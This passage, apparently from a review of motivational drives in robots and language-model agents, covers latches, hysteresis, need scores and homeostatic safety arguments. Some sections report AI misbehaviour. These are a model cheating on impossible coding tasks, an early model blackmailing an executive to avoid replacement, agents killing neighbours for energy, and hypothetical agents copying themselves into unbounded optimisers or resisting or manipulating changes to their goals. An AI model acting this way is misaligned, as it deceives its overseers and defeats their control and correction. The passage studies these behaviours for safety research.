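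Even with a flexible latch, an agent loses more time the more often it is interrupted, and each added drive creates more chances for interruption. Rohlfshagen and Bryson therefore recommend giving an agent only a few high-level drives that can interrupt one another.

#### A ramp in place of a latch

*Extended Ramp Goal Module* (Gaudl and Bryson, 2014) later compared both latches with ERGo, a mechanism for game characters. In ERGo, each behaviour has an activation that climbs steadily, and the behaviour with the highest activation takes control. Its activation then climbs faster, by a factor between 1 and 2, and drops back once the goal is met.

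Suppose the factor is 1.5, so the current behaviour gains 1.5 per step while waiting behaviours gain 1. If the agent is eating, and eating starts at 10 and drinking at 9, then after ten steps eating is at 25 and drinking at 19, so eating has become harder to displace. But the agent can also send an urgency signal, which multiplies a behaviour's activation by the same factor at every step. If drinking becomes urgent at this point, it reaches 28.5 on the next step while eating reaches 26.5, and the agent switches to drinking.

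When interrupted, agents with ERGo died less often than agents with the flexible latch. They also groomed less, because the simulation had no signal for how much grooming was enough. The paper's example of a leaking water canister swaps δ and φ, so that δ is the upper threshold.

### Persistence from feedback

ERGo keeps an agent on task by strengthening whatever it is already doing. This kind of feedback can act as a latch without anyone setting a second threshold.

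Suppose a robot scores wandering at 0.5, and its score for eating falls as it eats. If it always does whatever scores highest, it stops eating when the eating score drops below 0.5. Now add a bonus of 0.2 to the score of the current behaviour. The robot keeps eating until its eating score, before the bonus, falls below 0.3. Wandering then gets the bonus and counts as 0.7, so the robot returns to its food only when the eating score rises above 0.7. While the eating score is between 0.3 and 0.7, the robot continues whatever it was already doing. This dependence of the switching point on the previous state is called hysteresis. Unlike the thresholds of a latch, these switching points move with the competing score. If wandering rises to 0.6, they become 0.4 and 0.8.

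Girard and colleagues built a Lego robot whose controller imitates the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that may select actions. The controller holds back every action and releases the one with the strongest support. A feedback loop then adds to the support for the released action, while a separate pathway limits the feedback so that the action cannot reinforce itself forever.

The robot "ate" on dark floor tiles, which gave it stored energy, and "digested" on light tiles, which turned the store into energy it could use. Girard and colleagues ran the same robot nine times with the basal ganglia model and ten times with winner-take-all. With the basal ganglia model, it typically ate for about 80% longer at a time and digested for about 50% longer, while with winner-take-all it made shorter, more frequent visits. Median energy levels were similar, and the robot survived for more than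 an hour in every run, so these runs do not show that feedback improves survival.

The longer visits helped when the robot could also rest, which used half as much energy as its other actions. Both versions rested about equally often, but the one with the basal ganglia model rested for more than three times as long at a stretch. That version took about 18% less energy from the tiles and kept its store fuller, at a median of 94% compared with 81%.

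Feedback may not explain all of this, because Girard and colleagues tuned the scores by hand for each controller, and several other weights also differed. To test dithering, they added a grooming action that competed with eating. The winner-take-all robot alternated between the two, whereas the basal ganglia robot could finish one before starting the other. They show this in example runs, without statistics.

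Feedback can also prolong a mistake. If the robot began to "eat" on a tile that wasn't dark, the feedback could keep it there until it ran out of energy. Girard and colleagues prevented this by multiplying darkness by the shortage of stored energy, much as Lewis and Cañamero multiplied cue by need.

#### Too little persistence and too much

The setting that makes such a model most persistent can differ from one choice to another. In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) varied a number that represents dopamine, a chemical messenger that affects how strongly the basal ganglia respond to their inputs. They first ran the model without a robot, holding the current action's score steady while they raised a rival's score from zero. At the dopamine level that gave the most persistence, or hysteresis, the rival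 had to reach 176% of the current action's score before it took over. That dopamine level was lower when the current action's score was higher.

They then used the model to control a small wheeled robot with a gripper. It began each trial "fearful", which kept it near the walls of its arena. As its fear variable fell and its hunger variable rose, it was supposed to pick up a cylinder and carry it to a lit corner. At intermediate dopamine levels, from 0.20 to 0.28, it succeeded in all 30 trials.

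At low levels, the robot moved slowly and sometimes left an action unfinished. In some trials it grasped a cylinder but stopped before raising its arm. Its sensors then registered the lowered arm as an obstacle, and the robot circled until the trial ended.

At high levels, the robot switched too often because the model no longer fully suppressed the losing actions, not because two needs were nearly equal. A little of the movement for seeking cylinders mixed with the movement for following a wall, so the robot drifted off course and lost contact with the wall. This lowered its score for wall-following, and it switched. At the two highest levels at which it ever completed the task, its successful trials took about 21 separate stretches of behaviour, when seven would have been enough. When Prescott and colleagues let only the winning action move the robot, the average fell to about nine. A latch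 on the drives would not necessarily have prevented the extra switching, because the fault lay in how the robot carried out its choice.

### Drives that suppress each other

Persistence can also arise among the drives, before the agent compares any actions. Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022), in *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, simulated two groups of neurons, one for each need. The larger a need, the more strongly it excites its group. Each group also excites itself and inhibits the other. When one group becomes more active, it suppresses the other, which then inhibits the first group less, so the difference between them grows. The activity settles into one of two patterns, each dominated by one drive. These patterns are called attractors because the system returns to them after a small disturbance.

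A simpler equation shows how this leads to a sudden switch. Let z measure which drive dominates, with positive values for hunger and negative values for thirst, and let d be the agent's need for food minus its need for water, on a suitable scale. Suppose z changes at the rate

d + z − z³

Every term is smooth, and the equation contains no threshold. If the needs are equal, so that d is 0, z can settle at either −1 or 1. Suppose z starts at −1, where thirst dominates, and the agent slowly gets hungrier. When d reaches 0.3, z has only moved to about −0.79, so thirst still dominates although hunger is the larger need. At about 0.385, the resting point on the negative side disappears. By the time d reaches 0.4, z has jumped to about 1.16 and the agent goes for food. The agent switches back only if d falls below about −0.385.

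Two agents with exactly the same needs, say with d at 0.3, can therefore act differently, as the two mowers did. If one was already drinking and the other was eating, each continues what it was doing. An engineer can read a mower's memory bit directly, but in these agents the memory is part of the activity that makes the choice. Unlike robots with adaptive priorities, the two agents have identical settings and differ only in what they have just been doing.

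Guerrero Rosado and colleagues tested their model on a simulated agent that had to keep warm and drink while the warm part of its world shrank. Over 50 runs, neither drive crowded out the other, and the agent tracked the warm area as it moved away. Both needs were harder to meet when the warm area was small, but the agent still favoured neither. The researchers did not compare the model with a latch or with plain winner-take-all, so the experiment shows that this mechanism can manage two needs, but not that it does so better than a simpler one. They also leave open how well it would work with more needs.

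Their last experiment tested a fix for a weakness in the design. A drive can stay dominant for a while after the agent has met the corresponding need, because the drive's group of neurons still excites itself and inhibits the other group. The researchers briefly inhibited both groups whenever the agent satisfied a need. With this reset, the agent kept both variables closer to their set points and balanced them more evenly. They report p < 0.001, but they calculated it from 100 successive slices of time, each averaged over the runs. Neighbouring slices are not independent, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

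The reset also removes some of the agent's history. Just after it, neither drive has much of an advantage, so two agents with the same needs and surroundings will usually make the same next choice, apart from random noise in the model.

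## Needs and drives in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that sends a language model a description of a situation, called a prompt, reads the reply, carries out the action it names and repeats the cycle. If a designer wants the agent to play a person who gets hungry, the program can keep a hunger score, change it every simulated hour and use it to decide when the agent eats. Or the designer can write "you are hungry" in the prompt. That sentence doesn't change when the agent eats, so the agent remains hungry until someone edits the prompt. Even if the designer does neither, the agent may hoard food because the model has learned from human writing what people do when food is short.

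Researchers can read a stored score or a prompt directly. To find a tendency that comes from the model's training, they have to vary the prompt and record the model's choices, or measure and alter its internal activity.

### Need scores kept by software

Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *CitySim*, simulated the residents of a city. Each resident has four scores between 0 and 1, for hunger, energy, safety and social connection. A high score means that the resident is satisfied, so the need is the shortfall. The scores affect behaviour in five steps:

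1. At the start of each day, a language model sets the scores from the resident's demographic details and the time.
2. During the day, each score falls at its own constant rate until it reaches zero.
3. The program compares each score with a threshold for that need. If several scores are below their thresholds, a fixed order decides which need is dominant: hunger, then safety, then tiredness, then social connection.
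4. The program adds the name of the dominant need to the text that describes the resident. A need with higher priority can interrupt a plan.
5. After an activity, the language model judges how it went and updates the scores.

If every threshold is 0.3, a resident with a hunger score of 0.29 and a safety score of 0.05 looks for food. With a hunger score of 0.31, it would look for safety instead. The scores fall smoothly, but the choice of dominant need doesn't depend on how far each score is below its threshold. Bougie and Watanabe's formula could also mean that the need with the lowest score takes priority, but they state the order in words.

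Thresholds also affect the residents' long-term goals. When the model revises these goals, usually once a month, it receives the proportion of the day that needs were above their thresholds. A resident whose hunger score stayed at 0.31 all day therefore counts as no less well fed than one whose score stayed at 0.9.

The rule has no second threshold at which a need stops being active, so the language model has to prevent dithering. If the hunger score falls by 0.05 an hour, the resident will be hungry again about 12 hours after a meal if the model raises the score to 0.88, but after only 36 minutes if the model raises it to 0.33.

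#### What the tests of these agents measured

Bougie and Watanabe tested how closely CitySim resembles real life. They ran 1,000 agents in a simulated Tokyo, and the share of time the agents spent on each activity closely matched a national survey. When GPT-4o compared anonymised daily routines to pick the more human-like one, it picked CitySim's more often than any rival system's. CitySim also predicted people's well-being better than the other agent simulations, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a conventional statistical model scored higher, at 0.45.

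These tests compare whole systems, and CitySim also has memories, beliefs and long-term goals. One of its rivals, *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023), also gives language-model agents changing needs, such as hunger, health and energy, and it scored 0.22 on the well-being test. Needs alone therefore don't explain CitySim's lead.

A better test removes the needs and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, ran this test on agents whose hunger and fatigue follow a formula based on drive-reduction theory. At each step, each need rises naturally and falls by however much the last action satisfied it. A language model judges how much each event changed other needs, such as safety and belonging.

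The researchers compared the agents' movements with those of 159 people in Beijing over a week. They report that removing any one of the agent's three modules, including motivation, raised errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3.2. Elsewhere they report that removing motivation raised errors up to tenfold on one measure of mobility. Either figure suggests that needs help an agent move around a city as people do. But the researchers removed the formula and the model's judgements together and did not replace them with a simple threshold, so the results don't show whether the needs had to be graded.

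### D2A and the objections to it

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, built an agent called D2A that chooses its own activities instead of waiting for instructions. Software around the model scores eleven desires from 0 to 10, lets the scores decay at random, and converts them into words for the model that plans the agent's day. D2A outperformed the other language-model agents it was compared with. Like CitySim, it was designed to simulate human activity realistically, not to keep an agent's needs small.

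D2A's planner receives text, but D2A's scores persist outside the model from one step to the next, so they are more than a description in a prompt. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, are therefore half right to object that D2A's desires "remain text-prompted rather than grounded in persistent need deficits".

Translating scores into words can turn a gradual decay into jumps in what the model reads. If the software has one phrase for scores of 7 and 8 and another for scores of 5 and 6, the text changes when the score falls from 7 to 6 but not when it falls from 8 to 7.

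Mikeda and Goertzel also object that D2A lacks a separate layer to set the agent's style of thinking and doesn't learn from the results of its actions. They want to add both, but a need can be persistent without either.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, instead criticise agents driven by needs for reacting only when an internal state gets low. Their system, ValuePlanner, gives an agent fixed weights on seven values, such as achievement and stewardship. A language model proposes goals that should raise the weighted total, and a conventional planner works out the actions. They report that, in a simulated household, ValuePlanner handled conflicting motivations in ways that agents driven by needs did not. However, one of their three measures was the total gain in value, which is what ValuePlanner tries to maximise.

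The complaint applies to an agent that waits for a need to reach a threshold before acting, but not to drive reduction in general, since an agent that learns from drive reduction can act before a need arises. ValuePlanner also needs something like satiation. Its evaluation gives less credit for repeating similar acts, because otherwise an agent could keep earning credit by cleaning a clean table.

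### A proposal for agents that mostly talk

Mikeda and Goertzel propose needs for agents whose main actions are things they write. These include competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation with the user, nurturing and legitimacy, which means staying within ethical and safety limits. The agent tries to keep each one within an acceptable band instead of maximising it. Each need produces an urge:

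urge = weight × φ(target − current level)

The function φ is nonlinear, for example an S-shaped curve. With one such curve, a gap of 0.2 gives an urge of about 0.05, a gap of 0.5 gives 0.5 and a gap of 0.8 gives 0.95, if the weight is 1. A steeper curve would behave almost like a threshold. (Mikeda and Goertzel define the second quantity in the bracket as the deficit, but then a larger deficit would produce a smaller urge, so it must be the current level.)

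The urges also set six "modulators", such as arousal and focus, which affect how the agent carries out its task. The agent then generates possible actions, such as asking a question, starting a search or staying silent, and scores them in two ways. A fast method prioritises the most pressing need, and a slow one takes all the agent's goals into account. The final preference is a weighted average of the two, and the fast method's weight rises smoothly with urgency. In the paper's example, a distressed student starts a session with a meditation guide. Expressing empathy scores highest under the fast method, while empathy followed by a breathing exercise scores highest under the slow one. The agent expresses empathy and then moves on to the breathing exercise.

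The slow method scores an action on several considerations for each goal and takes their geometric mean, so a low score counts heavily, as in Lewis and Cañamero's measure of discomfort. It then multiplies the result by one minus the strength of any objection. Mikeda and Goertzel say that this gives strong objections "veto-like force", especially on legitimacy or safety. But the formula applies each objection to only one goal and then adds up the goals. Suppose one reply scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.8 on legitimacy, with an objection of 1 on legitimacy. The objection reduces the legitimacy score to 0, which leaves a total of 0.9. A cautious reply that scores 0.4 on both goals totals 0.8, so the agent picks the first reply despite the full-strength objection. To work as a veto, the objection would have to apply to the whole score or remove the action before the agent compares scores.

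All of this is a proposal; Mikeda and Goertzel report no experiments and say they have not built a complete system. Their strongest argument is that motivation should exist as variables people can inspect, rather than only as text a model produces about itself. They also want utterances to be traceable to the state and abstract action behind them. The variables are hard to measure, however. A robot can read its battery charge from a gauge, but an agent has to infer from a conversation whether its user feels cared for. If a language model makes that judgement, the stored number is only as accurate as the model's reading of the conversation.

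### Survival behaviour without a survival goal

A model may also have motivations of its own. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for resources. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce. It gains 50 units from a food source and dies if its energy runs out. Agents can also share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

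The simulation tracks each agent's energy, and the prompt includes the current level at every step. No drive function turns this number into a tendency to act, and the prompt contains no instruction to survive. Any tendency to seek food must therefore come from the model's response to the text.

In one experiment, two neighbouring agents each started with 20 units in a world without food. In another, an agent was instructed to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poison zone, in which case the prompt included a warning that the agent would "die soon" if it stepped on the poison. The table shows how often agents attacked in the first experiment, with and without an added sentence calling the situation a game, and how often they followed the instruction in the second.

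| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" sentence added | Followed instruction, safe route | Followed instruction, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
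| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, so each probably comes from six trials. If so, agents gave up the task in 17 of 48 trials with poison and failed to follow the instruction in 3 of 48 without it. The danger clearly changed how some models behaved. GPT-4o agents often stopped at the edge of the poison or turned back.

The results do not look like a single survival drive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of the trials, but always walked into the poison when the task required it. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave away some of its energy, but it refused the poison route two times out of three. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, yet GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

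An agent may avoid the poison without wishing to survive. Dying would stop it from collecting treasure, so an agent that cares only about its task also has a reason to stay out, much as a delivery robot with no drive may learn to recharge. The agents that followed the instruction advanced about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them on the way. An experimenter could separate the two motives by letting the agent deliver the treasure before the poison takes effect.

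#### Are the models imitating stories?

The models learned from human writing, which includes many stories about characters who fight over the last of the food. An agent might attack because an attack is a likely next event in such a story. Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to human text, but they think the models absorbed general survival rules from it, and they call the result a genuine instinct.

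The added sentence about a game gives some evidence on this question. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that its attacks reflected real survival instincts instead of strategic play. But the energy levels and rules were the same in both versions, and a drive that depends on energy should have been equally strong. A model that continues a story would be expected to change its behaviour when the genre changes. The result therefore fits imitation at least as well as instinct, although it is weak evidence for either. With six trials per version, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack rate did not change at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero. (The paper's text describes Flash's result the other way round.)

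Masumori and Ikegami also replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording and saw similar behaviour, so the word "kill" was probably not responsible. But the rest of the prompt still suggested a struggle for life, with references to agents dying, a list of each agent's descendants and ages given as "steps survived". It also included a request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings". A stronger test would replace all of this with neutral terms, such as a token that is removed from a board when its counter reaches zero.

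The study also does not show whether the models' responses are graded. Both agents in the attack experiment always started with 20 units, so we can't tell whether they would have attacked more often at 10 or less often at 100. The easier worlds provide hints of both threshold and graded responses. Most GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, the threshold set by the rules. In a crowded world with two rich patches of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty, which looks like satiation, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

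### Changing the size of a penalty

Testing whether a response is graded requires varying the strength of its cause. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, using a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores the most points with 3. In some versions, they told the model that choosing 3 would cause it pain of a stated intensity. In others, they told it that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

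Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made at least one trade-off in which most responses favoured points until the stated pain or pleasure reached a certain intensity, and then most favoured avoiding the pain or gaining the pleasure. Llama 3.1 405B showed some graded sensitivity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain but tended to prefer points to pleasure, whatever the intensity.

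A model's majority choice can switch without the model having an internal threshold. Suppose a model chooses 3 in 90% of its responses at the lowest stated pain level, and in 70%, 55%, 45% and 20% as the pain increases. The majority switches between the third and fourth levels, although the model's tendency changes by only 10 percentage points there. The delivery robot that chose by softmax showed the same pattern at around 40% charge. Distinguishing a graded tendency from an abrupt one requires the full set of percentages.

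The result also depended on how the prompt expressed intensity. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a later study that extends the game, GPT-4o traded points against pain only when the prompt gave the intensity as a number. Claude 3.5 made this trade-off with both numbers and verbal descriptions, but made none for pleasure. A person might also respond differently to "pain of 7 out of 10" and "severe pain", but a designer who wants a model to respond smoothly to a need can't assume that every wording will work.

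*Beyond Mimicry* extends the game to rewards and penalties that do not use the words "pain" and "pleasure". This is a useful control because human writing contains many examples of people avoiding pain, and a model could reproduce that pattern whenever the word appears.

In the terms used for robots, these experiments test incentives. The prompt attaches a consequence to a choice, but the model has no internal variable that starts below a set point, and no amount of pleasure satisfies it. The pain is only described in the prompt, and choosing 3 has no further effect on the model. Keeling and colleagues ask whether such behaviour bears on sentience, but the trade-offs alone show only that a described penalty can change a choice.

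### Emotion-like activity inside a model

Researchers can also look for graded tendencies in a model's internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its internal activity across each emotion's stories. From each average, they subtracted the average over all the emotions and removed patterns that also occur in neutral text. They call the resulting pattern for each emotion an emotion vector.

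The strength of these patterns depends on what the text means. In one test, a user says they took a dose of a painkiller for back pain. As the researchers increased the dose from safe to dangerous, changing only the number in the prompt, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them artificially, which is called steering. They first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously chosen over another half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the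 time in the first case and 15% in the second. This was a large intervention, because the added signal was half as strong as the model's typical internal activity at that point.

#### Desperation and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that when the model faced programming tasks it could not complete honestly, the "desperate" pattern was weak at first, grew after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. The pattern faded once the cheating solution passed the tests. Strengthening it made the model cheat more often, while strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less.

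In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found compromising information about the executive replacing it. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases. Steering the model towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. Anthropic says the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

A stronger pattern can produce different behaviour rather than more of the same. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the executive's affair and so lost its leverage. The pattern may also not show in the model's writing. In some cases, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating while the model's written reasoning remained calm and methodical.

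These experiments are much better evidence of a causal tendency than the Sugarscape attacks, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly and left the prompt alone. They also make instinct and imitation look less distinct. The researchers found the activity patterns in stories about fictional characters, and the same patterns affect what the model does as an assistant, so what a model learned from fiction can influence its actions. If the attacks in the grid world arose in the same way, they would depend on whether the situation reads as desperate, and low energy would be only one part of that.

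*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Like a drive, the "desperate" pattern varies in strength and pushes the model towards certain acts. But nobody has identified a set point or an internal variable that it tracks, so the findings are not evidence of needs in the sense used for robots.

The pattern also does not persist the way a stored need does. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly reflect the passage the model is reading or about to write. When the model writes a story, they follow the characters' emotions and may then return to the assistant's. The model can still recover an earlier emotion from the text in its context window, the text it can use at one time. A robot's battery stays low if someone erases its log, but a model's "desperate" pattern would probably weaken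 if someone removed the failed attempts from its context, even though the programming task was still impossible.

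## Whether drives that can be satisfied make agents safer

An agent that always gains from having more of something never has a reason to stop. AI safety researchers often illustrate this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up everything within reach because its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that an agent would be safer if it had several satisfiable needs. He proposes a score that falls with the weighted squared distance of each variable from its set point. This score is similar to the drive functions of homeostatic reinforcement learning.

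Suppose an agent's set point is 100 paperclips and it has 90. Ten more would reduce its need, measured as the squared distance from the set point, from 100 to 0. Another ten would raise it to 100 again, so the agent stops, whereas a maximiser would value both batches equally. If the agent also needs energy and good relations with its operators, then the more it neglects those needs to make paperclips, the less worthwhile making more becomes. Pihlakas concludes that such an agent has little to gain from extreme acts, rests once its needs are met, and is easier to interrupt than a maximiser. He says he has used this kind of score in workforce-planning software for 15 years. But scheduling software cannot resist its users, so this experience is weak evidence that such agents are easier to interrupt, the claim that interests safety researchers most.

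An agent's total reward from reducing a drive cannot exceed the drive it starts with. But a need can grow very large, and the agent then has a lot to gain from drastic action. Pihlakas raises the case of a need that the agent can hardly reduce. If that need is 50, one unit of progress lowers its square by 99, compared with 19 for a need of 10, so the agent would neglect its other needs for slight progress on this one. Pihlakas says that an agent must sometimes give up on such a need, but the score does not reward it for doing so.

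### When a satisfied agent keeps working

An agent with exactly 100 paperclips may still try to protect them. Suppose it sees a 1% chance that a thief will take them all. A theft would leave a need of 100, which is 10,000 when squared, so the expected squared need is 100. The agent rates this as badly as being ten paperclips short for certain, so it has as much reason to build a wall around the bin as it had to make the last ten paperclips.

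Measuring the need as the squared distance from the target makes the problem worse, because squaring gives extra weight to rare, large losses. If the need were just the distance, the same risk would count as one missing paperclip. Accepting any count between 95 and 105 paperclips doesn't help, since a theft would take the count far outside that range.

An agent with bounded needs can still keep taking precautions after those needs are met if it plans or learns to keep its future needs small. The same ability lets a robot charge before its charger goes out of service. A thermostat never builds walls to keep the temperature steady, because it responds only to the present temperature. A designer can limit these precautions by penalizing every action, by shortening how far ahead the agent looks, or by letting it stop once the risk is low enough, but bounded needs do not provide any of these limits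 by themselves.

Pihlakas suggests that safety checks should have diminishing returns too, so that an agent doesn't use all its resources to prove that it is safe. The tenth check is then worth less than the first, but an agent with no other needs to meet will still run it if it has any value and uses no resources.

His other answer is that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably means to take them away, so the number in the bin does not have to stay at 100. Replacing the set point with a task that ends on delivery removes the reason for the wall, but it works only for one-off orders, and a robot has to maintain its battery charge for as long as it operates.

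Many jobs also have no natural set point. A delivery robot can always deliver another parcel, and Pihlakas accepts that goals such as making money are unbounded. He would give them diminishing returns to keep them from outweighing all other goals, but the agent would always have more to gain. If it values money by its square root, going from 100 to 101 units adds about 0.05, which is small but enough to keep it working when its other needs are met.

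### Handing the work to a maximiser

A commenter on the post described a "lazy" agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant, so it doesn't bother to build a fortress around the bin. But it could rent a server, copy its own code and remove the part that makes it lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to raise the probability of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%, with almost no effort from the original. The commenter thought that adding more needs would not help, because the agent could satisfy them while the copy built the fortress.

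Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but replied that homeostasis is only one of several properties that a safe agent needs. He also argued that making the copy would have a drawback for the original agent, which would be accountable for the copy's actions. He added that a properly built copy would take the original's other needs into account, and would stop improving the walls when those needs began to go unmet.

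This reply works only for harms that the agent's needs measure. If the agent needs to keep its budget near a set point and the fortress uses up that budget, the agent has a reason to restrain the copy. If the fortress blocks a neighbour's driveway and no need measures that, the agent loses nothing. Legal accountability has a similar gap, because it deters an agent only if the penalty affects something the agent cares about. Someone therefore has to write a list of needs that covers everything worth protecting, and the difficulty of doing that is much of why it is hard to give an AI safe goals.

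Another commenter liked the design for agents of roughly human ability and speed that cannot make many copies of themselves. The lazy agent's trick is mostly unavailable to such agents. The comment gives no reassurance about more capable agents.

### When someone changes the set point

Pihlakas argues that a satisfied agent has no strong reason to prevent people from giving it new goals. He recommends designing the agent to expect its set points to change, so that long-term plans are of little use to it. He would also give it a need to be agreeable and a need to avoid harming its operators.

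An agent whose drive is fully satisfied may still resist its operator. Suppose the agent has 100 paperclips, which is its set point, and the operator wants to lower the set point to 0 and recycle them all. If the agent judges the future by its present set point, it foresees a shortfall of 100 paperclips, or a squared need of 10,000, and has a strong reason to resist.

The designer could instead have the agent judge the future by whatever set point applies at the time. The agent then has no reason to resist changes to its set point, but it may have a reason to cause them. A robot at 60% charge with a set point of 100% has a need of 40 points. If it can persuade someone to lower the set point to 60%, the need disappears without any charging. Pihlakas says that an agent should neither resist such changes nor cause them, and that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

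### Limiting how often an act is worth repeating

A need with a set point can still lead to endless activity if it keeps coming back. Pihlakas gives the example of novelty, which can satisfy a person only for a while. An agent with such a need rests between bouts of activity, but its total consumption grows without limit over time.

Hormetic alignment, a proposal from 2025, limits how often an agent can usefully repeat a behaviour. It is named after hormesis, in which a small dose of something does good and a large dose does harm. Suppose each batch of paperclips is worth 10 to an office but adds clutter, which reduces that value by 2 for the first batch of the day, 4 for the second, 6 for the third and so on. The first four batches are then worth 8, 6, 4 and 2, the fifth is worth nothing, and the sixth does harm. An agent that counts both effects makes four batches and stops. If the clutter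 clears overnight, it makes four more the next day, so its daily output is limited but its total output is not.

This gives the designer a way to define "enough" for a behaviour that has no obvious set point. But the designer has to know how quickly the harm builds up and fades, and count the right thing. If paperclips, staples and drawing pins each have their own limit, an agent can clutter the office three times as fast without exceeding any of them. Pihlakas describes a similar error with squared needs, in which one large deviation is split into many small ones. A deviation of 10 counts as 100, but ten deviations of 1 add up to only 10.

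### Homeostatic benchmarks

These arguments concern what an agent with bounded needs would want, but experiments have mostly tested whether agents can learn to behave as such needs require. Pihlakas's *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2025) describes a set of small simulated worlds for testing this. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing food, drink, coins or dangers, depending on the benchmark. In the homeostatic benchmarks, it loses points when its level of food or drink is too low or too high.

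Pihlakas tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three kinds of neural network. He trained each combination for about a million steps, tested it on 100 episodes of 400 steps, and repeated the whole process 100 times. To save money, he gave GPT-4o-mini one training episode and one test episode per benchmark. For comparison, he included an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. The table gives average scores in worlds whose layout changed between episodes.

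| Benchmark | Random moves | Best trained learner | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, target range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, target ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| Two agents sharing food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

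The best learners collected unlimited food almost perfectly. When the benchmark also penalised too much food, they did no better than moving at random, although a simple set of rules could do the task. When the layout stayed the same throughout training and testing, the best score for a single food need rose only to −72.91.

Some of the scores suggest that the agents starved rather than overate. GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that, −185.50, with two. On fixed layouts, two versions of another learner got the same pair of scores. An agent can't eat and drink at once, so one that overate would have had different scores for the two needs. The simplest explanation is that these agents neither ate nor drank during the tests. Readers can't distinguish this failure from runaway consumption by the overall score alone. The difference matters because only runaway consumption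 resembles the paperclip maximiser.

Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. Pihlakas reports cases in which a learner did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. And a high score doesn't always reflect good judgement. In a benchmark where food regrows more slowly as it runs out, an agent moving at random scored 9.04, while the handwritten rules scored 0.64, because the random agent took so long to find food that the food had time to spread.

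None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent with bounded needs is easier to correct or avoids building a maximiser. Pihlakas plans to test both. In one planned benchmark, other agents can change the agent's objectives, and the agent can obstruct those changes. In another, the agent can create aligned subagents or runaway optimisers, and has to learn to create only the aligned ones.

### Language models that overshoot their targets

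In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models similar tasks without a map to navigate. They tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, ten times on each of four tasks. Each trial lasted 100 steps. At each step, the model read the current levels and its latest reward, then replied with the amounts to consume.

| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep one variable near a target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
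| Keep two variables near their targets | Both models sometimes overshot one target without limit |
| Divide a fixed amount between two goals with diminishing returns | Both often gave everything to one goal; a hint to balance them helped |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | One model took too much, the other too little, but neither exhausted it |

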